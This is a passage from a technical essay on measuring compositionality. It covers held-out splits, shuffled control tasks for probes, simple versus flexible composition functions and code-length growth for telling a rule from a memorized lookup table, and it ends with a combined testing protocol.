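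Both words in a withheld sentence must still appear in training. If 16 sentences are withheld at random, the chance that some word loses all its training sentences is below one in 20,000. A more serious problem is that small languages leave few combinations to withhold. A function that adds one vector per word needs at least M(V − 1) + 1 well-chosen sentences before it can predict the rest. That is 15 of the 64 sentences here, but three of the four colour-shape pairs, which leaves only one pair to test.

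In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test small sets of attribute combinations by leaving out one combination at a time, which keeps as many as possible for fitting. One of their datasets has 14 groups of film raters, defined by two genders and seven age ranges, and another has 90 combinations of concepts in dialogue sentences. They first average all vectors with the same combination, so that no copy of the missing one stays in the training data. They then estimate a vector for each attribute from the remaining combinations, add the vectors for the missing combination's attributes, and check whether the nearest real vector is the one left out.

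The data has to be split by sentence, so that no withheld sentence also appears in training. In the 64-object experiment, which has 50 pairs for each object, a random split of the pairs would almost certainly leave copies of every withheld sentence in training. A table would then get them all right, and the test would not separate it from a rule.

The same thing happens in published benchmarks. SCAN consists of 20,910 commands, such as "run twice and jump", which a model translates into sequences of actions. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) report that in SCAN's random split, each test command without a conjunction still appears in training eight times on average after 98 per cent of the training set is removed. They suspect that this split tests only *weak systematicity*, the ability to handle new combinations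 of words that have all appeared in the same positions before. The 64-object test also tests nothing beyond weak systematicity.

A withheld test item can duplicate a training item without looking like it. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained one network to describe a transformation of a coloured grid in eight invented symbols and another to carry it out. The training examples included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions, so a withheld sequence of operations could be equivalent to one the networks had already seen. When every withheld sequence was compared with every training sequence, only 6 of the 212 withheld pairs of operations were really new, compared with 100 of the 300 triples. Capone therefore tested generalization on the triples.

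A partial table can pass even a test that uses only sentences withheld from training. Suppose sentences have three words from a vocabulary of ten, and f stores an arbitrary entry for each combination of the second and third words. If the researcher withholds scattered sentences, training still covers all 100 of these pairs, and f answers every test question correctly. To detect the table, the researcher has to withhold all ten sentences that end with a particular pair.

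*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) tested models on new rules made of several components. When every pair of components had occurred in some training rule, models given a description of the new rule did far better than a baseline with no information about it. When some pairs were new, the accuracy of these models fell to 34.6 per cent, 17.5 points below the baseline. Models given examples instead of a description stayed 13 points above the baseline.

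Failure on new combinations is harder to interpret than success, because the learner may have missed a rule that exists. For example, a memorization leak distorts a network's answers to new combinations even when plain addition would solve the task. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) avoids splitting the data. It asks language models to write down the rules behind a dataset, then scores how short and how accurate their descriptions are. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced short descriptions with very many errors, while DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 were more accurate but compressed less. Under this method, a stored table would appear as a long description with few errors.

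### Shuffling the meanings

A shuffled control needs no withheld sentences, so it also suits small languages. The researcher estimates the code length of the meanings given the sentences, randomly reassigns the meanings to the sentences, and estimates the code length again with the same network and training procedure. Shuffling removes any rule, leaving only a table to store. For the 64-object language, an ideal learner that can use either a rule or a table needs 48 bits for the rule before the shuffle and 384 bits for the table after it. If the original language is already arbitrary, the learner needs 384 bits both times.

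The shuffle must give all 50 copies of a sentence the same meaning. If it moves meanings between individual samples, the copies get conflicting meanings, and memorizing them no longer helps. The 3,200 pairs then take about 19,200 bits, and a 384-bit table looks highly structured by comparison. Renaming words doesn't work either, because swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the language leaves the rule just as short.

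The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. High accuracy could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, or that the probe has memorized a tag for each word. To find out which, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

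A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags but only 71.2 per cent on the random ones. The linear probe's accuracy on the real tags is therefore much better evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the larger probe's hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 per cent and left its accuracy on the real ones almost unchanged. Training on fewer sentences also helped, but dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not help consistently.

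Voita and Titov (2020) repeated the comparison with code lengths in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The table gives their results for a probe with two hidden layers, using a variational code for its weights. Layer 0 holds ELMo's vectors for single words, before the model takes context into account.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
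|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 | 267,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103,000 | 612,000 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags. This makes sense, because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" also depends on context. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer represents the memorized list better than the real tags. Ranking by code length corrects this, since the random tags took over 60 per cent more bits. Prequential coding gave a similar result, with 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones.

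The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths. At layer 0, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly with eight of them, whereas code length ranked them correctly with all ten.

In the last column of the table, the random tags took more than twice as many bits at layer 2 as at layer 0, even though they follow the same kind of list at every layer. This is presumably because later layers make it harder to tell which word is which. A code length is therefore useful only in comparison with another from the same representation.

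Critics have questioned whether random tags are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unnatural, because "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and that the best model for it is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. By the usual reasoning, this score made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection that the task is unnatural is weaker for semantics functions, because a shuffled language keeps the same sentences, meanings and frequencies. But a shuffle destroys every regularity at once, so a longer code afterwards doesn't show which one the learner was using.

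Restricting the shuffle can test whether a probe relies on a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's intermediate state leads to a correct answer. States early in a chain of reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers examined still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

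For the 64-object language, the equivalent is to shuffle meanings only among sentences with the same first word. If the first word gives the colour, the shuffle preserves that 24-bit rule but turns the shapes into a table of 64 × 3 = 192 bits. This raises the total for a fully regular language from 48 bits to 216, but a language whose shapes were already arbitrary stays at 216.

A shuffled control adds little when the test uses withheld sentences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not apply when the training and test words are entirely different, because a memorized list can't help with new words. Similarly, any learner's accuracy on the withheld sentences of a shuffled language would be at chance, so code length is the better measure for a shuffled language.

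One shuffle is not enough, because it cannot show how widely the control's results spread. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used two random controls whose results differed more in spread than in average, so it judged each real result against the spread of its control. With 99 shuffles, an arbitrary language has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting a shorter code than all of them. The order of the samples also adds variation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) averages over ten.

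### Simple and flexible functions on the same data

Another way to look for a table is to fit several functions, from plain addition to a multilayer network, to the same vectors and compare how well they fit the training data and predict new combinations. If addition predicts new combinations as well as the network does, the mapping does not need a table. If only the network fits the training data and none of the functions predicts new combinations, the network has probably memorized the training data.

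Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, used 823,000 phrases and four language models to test how well the vector of a phrase such as "green eggs and ham" can be predicted from the vectors of its two parts, "green eggs" and "and ham". They compared an *affine* function, which multiplies each part's vector by a single number and adds the results to a constant vector, with simpler functions and a three-layer network. They trained each on between 0.005 and 100 per cent of the training data and measured the area under the learning curve. The affine function did better than the network for six of the eight kinds of vector they tested.

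The raw scores are hard to interpret because these models' vectors all point in nearly the same direction. For one kind of RoBERTa vector, copying only the left-hand part of the phrase gave a cosine similarity of 0.9985, where 1 is perfect. Liu and Neubig therefore divided each function's error by its distance from the vector of a random phrase. For averaged BERT vectors, this error ratio was 0.21 for the affine function, 0.23 for the network, 0.39 for plain addition and 0.22 for copying the right-hand part alone. A simple function clearly suffices here, but most of its success comes from one of the two parts, so the result is weak evidence that the vectors combine both.

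A simple function for the vectors also provides little information about idioms. Liu and Neubig asked people to rate about a thousand phrases for compositionality, and the ratings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with how well the affine function predicted the vectors.

The contrast disappears if the composition function is too flexible. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, built nine artificial codes for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes, two of them arbitrary. With a linear composition function, Andreas's tree reconstruction error was high for the arbitrary codes. When they replaced the linear function with a small neural network, the error became low for those codes too. If the alphabet has 25 symbols, that network has about 10,000 parameters, while a list of all 625 two-symbol messages takes only about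 5,800 bits. The measure can't detect the memorization because it uses the same objects for fitting and scoring, but scoring the network on withheld objects could.

Restricting the function creates the opposite problem. One of the nine codes is trivially compositional: one symbol names the colour, the other names the shape, and the object is whatever fits both. In six others, the parts interact. One of these expresses "circle" as "not a box". In another, the first symbol depends on the difference between the colour's number and the shape's number, and the second depends on their sum. Korbak and colleagues call this *non-trivial compositionality* and point out that natural language is full of it. For example, a good cook is not just a cook who is also a good person.

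Most of the seven measures that Korbak and colleagues compared gave such codes low scores, as if the codes were arbitrary. A neural network trained on 80 per cent of the objects also had low accuracy on the withheld combinations for five of the six codes. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the network may have lacked the capacity to learn the interactions. Only tree reconstruction error with the linear function gave all six codes a high score.

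Addition can fail even when the rule is perfectly regular. Suppose "big" doubles an animal's usual length and "small" halves it, and the usual length is 10 centimetres for a mouse and 300 for an elephant. A small mouse is then 5 centimetres long, a big mouse 20 and a small elephant 150. Addition predicts 20 + 150 − 5 = 165 for a big elephant, but the right answer is 600. The rule requires storing only four numbers. If the researcher had recorded the logarithms of the lengths, addition would have been exactly right, so the test's result depends on the choice of scale.

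Codes can also generalize without recognizable parts. In Capone's experiment, the message for a pair of operations included the usual message for one of them in at most 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent by chance, so a measure of symbol reuse would have detected almost none. Yet a new network that learned the code carried out 11 to 15 per cent of the new triples correctly, compared with 0.4 per cent when Capone shuffled the messages between examples.

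The compression definition handles interacting parts better in principle. In one synthetic experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues built vectors from a grammar in which each rule combined its parts through a different matrix. No single linear function fits such data, but C(Z) fell only because each additional rule added a matrix to f.

### How fast the code grows

Identifying a lookup table requires measuring how code length grows with the size of the language, rather than a single code length. The table below gives the ideal total code lengths for languages of different sizes, where each sentence has its own object, and the average number of random samples needed to see every sentence at least once.

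| Words per position (V) | Positions (M) | Sentences | Samples to see them all | Memorizer, bits | Rule learner, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 54 | 64 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 304 | 384 | 48 |
| 16 | 2 | 256 | 1,570 | 2,048 | 128 |
| 8 | 3 | 512 | 3,490 | 4,608 | 72 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,096 | 36,400 | 49,152 | 96 |

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the memorizer's total by five or six and the rule learner's by about three. Adding a third position multiplies the memorizer's total by 12 and the rule learner's by only 1.5. These ratios are more reliable than the totals, because an estimator that always uses three times too many bits still gives the right ratio. However, the sample has to grow with the language, or the memorizer's total will level off.

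If researchers can't enlarge a language, they can often shrink it instead. Keeping four of the eight words in each position reduces the 64-sentence language to 16 sentences, and choosing different words gives many such languages to average over.

Growth with N also helps distinguish a table from a rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows that if a learner always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its data, and the correct rule takes k bits, a number of samples proportional to k/ε is enough to reduce its error to ε. A table eight times as long as a rule should therefore need up to about eight times as many samples. In the 64-object language, the memorizer needs 293 samples before fewer than 1 per cent of the next sentences are new to it, while the rule learner needs 40 before fewer than 1 per cent contain a new word.

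Repeated sentences blur this difference, but a researcher can avoid the problem by counting bits only the first time each sentence appears. The number of bits per sentence then stays at about six for the memorizer and falls to zero for the rule learner. If the vectors are noisy, the researcher has to subtract the correction bits first, as Whitney and colleagues do when they compute surplus description length.

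*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows how a growth test can mislead. It trained language models on arithmetic problems that included answers from a false rule, which added an entry from a stored list to the correct product. The list had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models favour short descriptions, they should prefer the correct rule more strongly as the list gets longer, and at first they seemed to. But models that had not learned the list spread their probability over its entries, and the scoring counted only one entry as the false answer. Counting all of them removed the trend. Models with 86 million parameters then scored 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent for the four lists, where 50 would mean no preference.

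### A combined protocol

The tests fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to run them together. For a fixed set of sentences and vectors, a reasonable order is:

1. List the distinct sentences, average the vectors of repeated ones, and look for disguised copies.
2. Create two artificial languages of the same size, with the same noise and number of samples. Give one a known rule and the other a random table. Put both through every later step.
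3. Withhold a quarter of the sentences, and repeat this four times so that every sentence is withheld once. In sentences of three or more words, withhold whole pairs of words as well.
4. Fit addition, a linear function and a neural network to the remaining sentences, and score all three on the withheld ones.
5. Measure the code length of the real language and of at least 99 shuffled versions, using the same sample orders for all of them.
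6. Repeat the measurement with smaller vocabularies, and compare the growth with that of the two artificial languages.

The artificial languages show whether the tests work at this size. If the network fails on withheld sentences even in the language with the known rule, its failure on the real one means nothing. The main patterns to expect are these:

| Mapping | Withheld sentences | Code length after a shuffle | Growth with vocabulary |
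|---|---|---|---|
| Table | All functions fail | About the same | Like the artificial table |
| Rule with independent words | Addition succeeds | Much longer | Like the artificial rule |
| Rule with interacting words | Only the network succeeds | Longer | Slower than the artificial table |

If the network can't learn the interactions, the last kind of rule will fall in the first row. The encrypted vectors also belong there, because no efficient learner can find their key.

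Many real mappings will fall between these cases. *Information Structure in Mappings*, a 2025 thesis, argues that models and natural languages nearly always combine memorization with generalization, so the question is how much of each a mapping uses. Scoring each attribute separately helps show which parts are memorized and which follow a rule. If the first word of the 64-object language always gives the colour but the way shape is expressed is arbitrary for each object, a learner names only about one in eight withheld objects correctly. Separate scores show that it gets every colour right and does no better than chance on the shapes.
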